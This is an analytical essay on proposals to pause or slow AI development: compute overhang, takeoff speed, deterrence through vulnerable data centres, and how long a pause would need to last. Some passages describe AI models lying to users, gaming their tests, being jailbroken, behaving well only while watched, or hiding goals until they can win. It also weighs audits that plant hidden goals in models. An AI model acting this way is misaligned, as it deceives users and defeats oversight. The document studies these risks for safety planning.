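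The suggested reasons also fit some slowdowns better than others. Companies that keep serving customers still have money and a reason to buy chips, and under Plan A they would buy them on an enormous scale. A government that ends a pause by choice might keep many restrictions, but if an agreement collapses because one side cheated, the other side has little reason to keep any.

Another reader suggested the American navy as an example, since it built aircraft carriers quickly after the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s lapsed. The researcher found the ship tonnage data unreliable, and a naval historian attributed the growth to the war. An AI agreement might also end in a confrontation in which governments spend as much as they can.

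### How much Plan A would store up

Plan A would hold back algorithms while compute grows, creating an unusually large overhang. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares the new data centres to flammable structures that a city builds while holding off a fire. As Forethought reads the plan, the world's compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes runaway AI progress about five times faster. Two tenfold increases make it 25 times faster, and four make it about 600 times faster. Runaway progress that would have taken a year without the plan would take two weeks if the plan collapsed in 2033 and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

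These figures depend heavily on how much chips speed up research. With Gan's square-root rule, the same year would shrink to about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040. In the online discussion of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a reader objected that even estimates like these ignore waiting time. If a researcher has to wait a week to see how an attempt went, extra chips do not produce the result any sooner. Compressing a year into a day would require finding a way around nearly every such delay, with no time to test it.

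Unused algorithms would add to the overhang. Plan A lets researchers publish new methods while regulators ban the dangerous ones, so a country that broke the deal could apply all the banned methods at once. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to join a race.

Forethought notes that how much faster progress after a slowdown matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been anyway. Someone who thinks runaway progress is 99 percent likely to kill everyone would see little added harm in speeding it up. But someone who thinks a compute shortage would have prevented runaway progress, and puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent, could conclude that the plan creates the danger it was meant to avoid.

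### Building fewer chips

The simplest remedy is to limit chip production as well as training. PauseAI, in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, supports pausing improvements in relevant hardware too. Belrose thought this would be politically harder than limiting training, because people also use these chips for games, science and business.

A limit has to cover the number of chips as well as their quality. Plan S, the nearly complete halt, would let chip factories keep expanding slowly under regulation. One reader objected that this could leave the world with much more compute, and a faster takeoff, when the halt ended.

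Forethought would ban new AI data centres and chip factories at first, and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. Its best argument is that this choice is easier to reverse. If developers find they need more compute to build safe systems, governments can allow more chips, although building them takes time. If governments allow more chips first and then find they cannot control them, they have to persuade the owners to destroy very valuable property.

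The drawback is that developers with few chips have less room for safer but less efficient methods, such as readable reasoning. Better algorithms also leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. Forethought suggests favouring algorithms that work only at large scale, or designing algorithms for chips that secret projects don't have. It leans towards its own plan but isn't sure which is safer.

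Building chips that cannot train models could combine the two remedies. A Plan A co-author suggests making large numbers of chips with an approved model built into the hardware. These chips would serve customers during and after a slowdown without adding much to the overhang.

### Data centres within the rival's reach

Plan A is designed to stop the United States and China from using their new data centres if the deal collapses. The United States would build its data centres in Mongolia, beside China, and China would build its data centres in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the other country.

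The plan puts the data centres where their owners cannot defend them. If the deal broke down, the owners would be expected to destroy the sites as they left, to keep the rival from capturing them. The co-author thinks that if the data centres were in safer places, the countries might go to war over them, or the sites might survive because destroying them was too costly. Each country would also keep a smaller reserve of chips elsewhere. These reserves would roughly match the balance of power before the deal, so both countries would return to something like their old positions.

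Forethought finds three weaknesses in this arrangement. The first is that if runaway progress took only days, a country would have to notice cheating almost at once, before the cheater finished or copied its new models to another site.

The second is speed. A cheating country might have disabled the shut-off mechanism in its chips, or might fly in troops to protect its data centres. A third capable power makes this harder. If Europe's data centres were split between sites near the United States and sites near China, neither country could destroy them all without the other's help.

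The third weakness, which worries Forethought most, is that governments might not carry out the threat. A country that destroyed its rival's data centres would lose its own in return. To stop the rival from rebuilding quickly, it would also have to destroy the rival's chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the economy.

A government that thinks losing all this is a fifth as bad as an AI catastrophe would carry out the threat only if doing so lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 20 percentage points. A president who put the danger of a race at 10 percent would never carry it out. In Gan's example, the threat to restart a race has the opposite problem, because nobody believes it if racing is too dangerous.

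By 2040 in Plan A, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute and China has 20 percent, but in the reserves the split is 80 percent to 8. Destroying the data centres would therefore reduce China's compute from a little over half of America's to a tenth. The United States would have a strategic reason to carry out the threat to destroy them if China cheated, whereas China would greatly weaken its own position by punishing the United States for cheating.

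Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval if they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could wreck much of the world economy before anyone could stop it. The proposal would also require governments to trust AI systems with weapons during a slowdown that exists because they do not yet know how far to trust AI.

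### Restarting by plan or by collapse

The overhang is much less dangerous if rules limit the compute companies can use for capability research after the slowdown ends. After a two-year pause, a company that could use only 3 percent of its compute for this research, instead of 50 percent, would go through the takeoff period in the original 18 months. Gan's plan to learn first and then repeat the full-speed path works in the same way. But the company would still have the other 97 percent of its chips, so the cap would have to hold until the dangerous period was over.

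Someone must also decide that alignment is good enough for the planned restart. When OpenAI paused training in September 2026, it decided for itself when to resume, and a company under commercial pressure is a poor judge of whether it should. PauseAI wants development to resume only when there is broad agreement that people know how to build aligned AI, however powerful, and can do so carefully and democratically. It would allow some approved training runs before then.

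Plan A sets one standard for giving limited authority to top-expert AI systems and, according to Astral Codex Ten, a higher one for building superintelligence. People would rely heavily on those systems' judgment in deciding whether to build superintelligence, so a mistake in the first decision would make the second unreliable.

If two governments have to agree before development resumes, each has reasons unrelated to safety to agree or refuse. A country that is behind but catching up gains from a longer pause, while the leader gains from an early restart. Belrose expected the decision to become a political fight with little connection to the state of safety research. Agreeing on tests and pass marks before the pause begins would help, since neither government would yet know which side the results would favour.

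Genetic engineering offers a small example of a planned restart. In 1974, biologists stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In 1975, scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, replaced the pause with strict guidelines, some of which regulators later relaxed. The biologists had far less money at stake than AI companies do, and no country feared that a rival's research would let the rival control the world.

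If the slowdown collapses, by contrast, nobody chooses how fast AI development goes. Both countries would probably race, using all their chips and all the methods they had banned. China would also start closer to the United States than it is now, because Plan A gives it more compute and makes American algorithms public. Forethought worries that China might then win and impose a worldwide dictatorship, though it thinks Plan A lowers the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises this risk.

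Whether the risk of collapse is a reason to reject a deal depends on the alternative. One Plan A co-author estimates a 95 percent chance of a great future if the plan goes well and a 20 percent chance without a slowdown. On those estimates, a deal with an even chance of failing would give about a 48 percent chance overall, even if failure left no hope of a great future. For someone who accepts the 95 percent estimate but thinks the chance without a slowdown is already 80 percent, the same deal would be worthwhile only if the chance after a collapse were at least 65 percent.

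### When a pause is worse than no pause

The same co-author warns that an early or badly run slowdown can leave the world worse off. That risk is more serious if chips pile up during the slowdown. PauseAI partly agrees, warning that a compromise might be worse than no pause, for example if one country paused while less careful developers continued, or if governments failed to enforce an international agreement.

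The table gives rough estimates, based on Gan's numbers, of how many times more dangerous a restart would have to be than development without a pause to cancel the gain from two years of safety research. It leaves out the small danger of the pause itself.

| Rate of safety learning, relative to Gan's value | Increase in danger that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|
| Same | 7.9 times |
| Half | 2.8 times |
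| One quarter | 1.7 times |
| One tenth | 1.2 times |

After a two-year pause, takeoff is about 2.8 times faster. If danger rose in proportion to speed, the pause would still help at Gan's rate of learning, achieve nothing at half that rate, and do harm at a quarter of it. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* also finds that pausing only software progress when powerful AI is near can greatly raise the maximum speed of takeoff, because developers can run more AI researchers once takeoff begins.

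The claim is plausible for a pause in which researchers learn little and which ends abruptly, but much less convincing for one that moves compute into safety research and limits the speed of the restart. The Plan A co-author also fears the loss of a national lead, but that is a separate danger that a joint pause mostly avoids.

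## Whether a few years would be enough

Most slowdown proposals would gain between a year and a decade. People who think alignment is hard consider that far too little, even if the pause starts in time. They want governments to halt development until alignment is solved, which could take several decades. People who think alignment is fairly easy object that even a year or two of delay would sacrifice too much.

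### Why some people want decades

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building superintelligence with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. A central part of their case is that alignment has to work the first time developers build a system that could overpower people. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on Earth but cannot bring back for repairs.

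Engineers normally depend on second chances. Suppose a project has to solve ten unfamiliar problems, and each attempt at a problem has an 80 percent chance of success. The chance that every first attempt works is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. With up to three attempts at each problem, the chance of solving all ten rises to about 92 percent. Developers can practise on weaker AI systems, but a system that cannot win a conflict with people has different reasons to behave well from one that can. Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only at levels of capability where people could not recover from a failure.

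The pessimists also think researchers would struggle to recognise progress, because a model that stops lying in tests may only have learned to recognise tests. Training produces a model's behaviour by adjusting hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers, and nobody can reliably explain why a model made a particular choice or directly give it a chosen goal. Researchers could therefore publish hundreds of papers during a two-year pause and still not agree on whether the problem had become smaller.

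Scher and colleagues call alignment research "too nascent" and point out that developers have failed at much easier tasks. People can still trick leading models into giving answers their developers try to prevent, and models lie to users and exploit flaws in their tests. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A suggested that people may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon.

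These failures are good evidence that present methods are unreliable, but they are little help in estimating how long it would take to develop better ones. Nobody knows how to infer from the fact that models can still be tricked that the work would take 30 years instead of five.

### A halt with no end date

Scher and colleagues propose an open-ended halt that would begin before AI can automate AI research and would let people keep using existing AI. They think an agreement between only the United States and China would probably fail within a couple of years, when the next closest developer caught up, so the halt would have to cover every country.

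They accept that the halt would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They still prefer it because they consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, and other industries take strict precautions against far smaller dangers.

An indefinite halt need not be permanent. One supporter says the group behind the draft agreement clearly intends for people to build superintelligence eventually, and regards never doing so as a catastrophe too. Tens of thousands of people signed a public statement in late 2025 under which a prohibition could end once there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably.

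According to Axios, researchers at the AI Futures Project think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow development until the world is ready. Even the version of Plan S that they like best would let AI improve again after at least three to five years, though much more slowly than under Plan A.

### What people would do with the time

Some supporters of a long halt want researchers to work on the theory of alignment without building stronger models. One participant in the Plan A discussion thinks this work will have almost no use for compute for a few more decades, and so would like the world to have as few AI chips as possible. Under Plan A, the world would build far more.

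A more ambitious idea is to raise human intelligence so that abler people can work on the problem. Its supporters mostly propose choosing or changing the genes of embryos. One of them thinks this could very likely raise intelligence by two standard deviations, or 30 IQ points, and may well raise it by three to six. The main doubt is whether the effects of many genes keep adding up at such extremes. Changing adults would be quicker, but a researcher who once proposed editing the genes of adult brains now calls that proposal "very overly optimistic". Others doubt that brain implants would help much.

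Another participant asked Kokotajlo why the AI Futures Project's sketch of Plan S left this idea out. He replied that it is only one of several ways the world could become better prepared. People might also reason better in public, develop reliable lie detectors, or make developers prove that their systems are safe. He worried that unusually intelligent children might race to build superintelligence and get there sooner.

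The participant thought those alternatives were much weaker. They argued that if everyone's IQ were three standard deviations lower, people would probably never notice the danger of superintelligence, so a world three standard deviations higher might have options nobody can think of today. Kokotajlo answered that he had imagined a small group of gifted children. He thinks raising the whole world that far is almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely even within 60. He also pointed out that many people at the companies now racing to build AI are highly intelligent.

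Kokotajlo's last point is a good reason to doubt that intelligence alone would make governments and companies more careful. It is a weaker objection to using a few thousand exceptional people as alignment researchers, because that would not require the whole population to change. The bigger difficulty is time, since a child born in 2032 would not turn 25 until 2057. If the technique takes 20 years to develop, the first such researchers would start work in the late 2070s. An agreement with a 6.7 percent yearly risk of collapse would have only about a 4 percent chance of lasting 45 years.

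### How much each extra year adds

The dispute over short pauses is partly about whether the early years bring most of the benefit. In an online debate about slowing the final period of very fast progress, one philosopher argued that each doubling of the period's length is worth about as much as the next, or more. On this view, stretching six months to a year does at least as much good as stretching ten years to twenty, and is far easier to achieve. An opponent replied that success may require solving several problems, and that solving only some of them would then achieve little.

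Each curve below represents one of the arguments, using invented numbers. Both start at a 6 percent chance of success, and *t* is the number of extra years.

- **Equal gains from each doubling.** The fast period lasts six months without a slowdown, and each doubling of its length adds 12 percentage points. The chance of success in percent is 6 + 12 × log₂(1 + 2*t*).
- **Four problems that researchers must solve together.** Without extra time, each has an even chance of a solution, and the chance that it stays unsolved halves every ten years. The chance of solving all four is (1 − ½ × 2^(−*t*/10))⁴. The opponent used this formula as an example.

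| Extra years | Equal gains from each doubling | Four problems together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 6% |
| 1 | 25% | 8% |
| 2 | 34% | 10% |
| 5 | 48% | 17% |
| 10 | 59% | 32% |
| 20 | 70% | 59% |
| 30 | 77% | 77% |

The two curves start and finish at almost the same place, but two years add 28 points on the curve with equal gains from each doubling and 4 on the four-problem curve. Someone who believes the equal-gains curve should prefer a two-year pause to a 20-year one if the shorter pause is more than 2.3 times as likely to happen. For someone who believes the four-problem curve, it would have to be more than 13 times as likely.

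The main argument for large early gains is that research usually has diminishing returns. A short delay also gives people time to react before it is too late. And gains must shrink eventually, because no probability can exceed 100 percent. On the four-problem curve, however, each extra year adds more than the last until year ten, and only then does the curve start to flatten. With eight problems, the yearly gains would keep growing until year 20.

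The opponent's problems include the welfare of AI systems, concentration of power and manipulation by AI, as well as alignment. Someone who wants all of these to go well has more reason to accept the joint curve than someone who only wants to prevent an AI takeover. The curve assumes that the problems are independent and that leaving one unsolved ruins everything. If one advance solves several problems, or if a partial solution is useful, the early years are worth more than the curve implies.

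Even for alignment alone, the starting risk affects how much each year of a pause helps. In Gan's takeoff model, ignoring the small danger of the pause itself, if the risk at full speed is 75 percent, the first year of a pause cuts it by 36 percentage points and the second by 23. If the risk is 99 percent and researchers learn just as fast, the first year cuts it by 18 points and the second by 36. A pessimist can therefore agree with Gan about the speed of research and still think that one year is much too short.

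### Replies to the demand for a longer halt

A longer halt is more likely to collapse before it ends. One Plan A co-author thinks an international deal has a 35 to 40 percent chance of dissolving or becoming badly impaired within five years. If Plan A failed after three years, stronger AI systems would already have done some alignment research. If a complete halt failed after three years, people would have gained time, but AI would have done much less of that research. Even if the deal were very stable, the co-author would expect a halt to give way to superintelligence within 30 to 100 years, because pandemics, nuclear war and secret projects would remain dangerous.

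Supporters of a halt answer that it may be easier to keep, because "train no new AI" is a simpler rule than deciding each year which systems are safe enough to build. Some would also destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them, and the machines those factories need. The participant who proposed this expects that, if the halt collapsed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading models again, leaving time for another agreement.

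China's effort to build its own machines for making advanced chips gives that estimate some support. One reader of the Plan A announcement says China had been trying since about 2019, and cites a press report that a Chinese team, including former engineers from the Dutch manufacturer ASML, completed a prototype in 2025 but had not yet produced working chips. Countries might rebuild faster if they kept the necessary knowledge and treated the work as an emergency. Dismantling the industry also requires far more of governments than a pause does, so it offers little to someone who doubts they would agree even to a pause.

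Another reply is that researchers may learn little from years without stronger systems, which is part of Plan A's case for letting AI keep improving. This is a serious problem for a long halt that relies on experiments, since researchers would eventually learn most of what they could from existing models. It matters much less to people who want theoretical work or more capable human researchers. Some of them think alignment is held back by work that AI isn't good at and won't be good at soon.

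A short pause can also become a long one, as Plan A's could if alignment were still unsolved in 2040. One of the plan's writers says that if AI could not be controlled all the way up to the level of top human experts, development would have to stop at a lower level. Another advocate of a controlled slowdown would try to raise human intelligence if AI systems could not do enough of the alignment research.

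This answers much of the objection if people can tell that they need more time. But the pessimists doubt that they can, and governments and companies may want to believe that alignment is solved. A critic of short pauses worries that people will build careers around solutions they trust too much, and then resist a longer halt. The rule for ending the pause can reduce this danger. A pause that lasts until both governments agree that researchers have met a standard will continue while either is unsure, whereas a pause with a fixed end date will expire unless both agree to extend it.

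### The objection that a few years cost too much

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, in this case ageing and disease. People who think alignment is nearly solved can use the comparison to reject even the short pause he often favours.

One commenter argues that if successful AI would prevent almost all deaths, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least the share of people who die in a year, about 0.75 percent. By this rule, a two-year delay would have to lower the risk by about 1.5 percentage points, and a ten-year delay by about 7.5.

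These thresholds can be compared with the illustrative beliefs about alignment in the first section's table:

| Belief about alignment | Gain from 2 years | Gain from 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly solved | 2 points | 3 points |
| Moderate difficulty | 30 points | 55 points |
| Needs decades or a new science | 2 points | 13 points |
| Gain needed under the rule | 1.5 points | 7.5 points |

A two-year delay narrowly passes the rule even for someone who thinks alignment is nearly solved, but a ten-year delay fails. For someone who puts the total risk at 10 percent, a delay of more than about 13 years would fail even if it removed the risk completely. Like Bostrom's analysis, the rule counts only people alive now. It also assumes that AI would end most deaths almost at once. If AI's medical benefits came more slowly, waiting would cause fewer deaths.

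Economic losses also grow with the length of a halt. At a real interest rate of 2 percent a year, delaying a fixed benefit by ten years reduces its present value by 18 percent, and delaying it by a century reduces it by 86 percent. The loss under Plan A would be less than 18 percent, because the economy grows rapidly during its slowdown.

Other critics think caution can get in the way of learning. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes Krier's complaint that the plan "leaves little space" for the uncomfortable trial and error that real life requires, and rejects it as a misrepresentation. Plan A does allow years of development below the level of superintelligence. Trial and error is a good way to fix failures that people survive and notice, so Krier's point is a stronger argument against freezing today's models than against delaying superintelligence.

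### What a pause could reveal

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) is a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares on behalf of the company Mechanize. Its title implies that anyone who asks for an indefinite halt should name the evidence that would end it, which is a fair demand. If a misaligned system would behave well until it could win, both sides expect good behaviour in ordinary tests, so that behaviour cannot settle the dispute.

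Researchers can design tests that distinguish the two views. One team could secretly train hidden goals into some models, and other teams could try to find them. Suppose researchers think a new system has a 50 percent chance of having a hidden goal, and an audit finds nothing. If the audit catches 80 percent of hidden goals and raises no false alarms, that chance falls to 17 percent. If the audit catches only 20 percent, the chance falls to 44 percent. Planted goals may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally, so a pessimist could reasonably use a lower catch rate than the experiments suggest.

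Several other results would give each side reason to change its mind, especially if both recorded their predictions before the pause began.

| What researchers would check | Result that favours a longer halt | Result that favours ending the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden goals that another team planted | Auditors often miss them, or find them only in weaker models | Auditors find nearly all of them, even when the other team tries hard to hide them |
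| Methods developed on weaker models | They fail on somewhat stronger ones in ways nobody predicted | They work without changes, and researchers predict the remaining failures |
| A list of open problems written at the start | Each solution reveals new problems, and the list grows | The list shrinks, and few new problems appear |
| Judgments by independent experts | They still disagree about what counts as progress | Former pessimists and optimists accept the same evidence |

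The list of open problems would also help settle the dispute about returns to time. If researchers solved most of the important problems in the first two years, a short pause would have been very valuable. If they solved a few but still could not align a system without the rest, the four-problem curve would look more accurate. Comparing methods across models requires somewhat stronger systems, so a complete freeze would leave that row of the table empty unless the agreement allowed a few monitored training runs.
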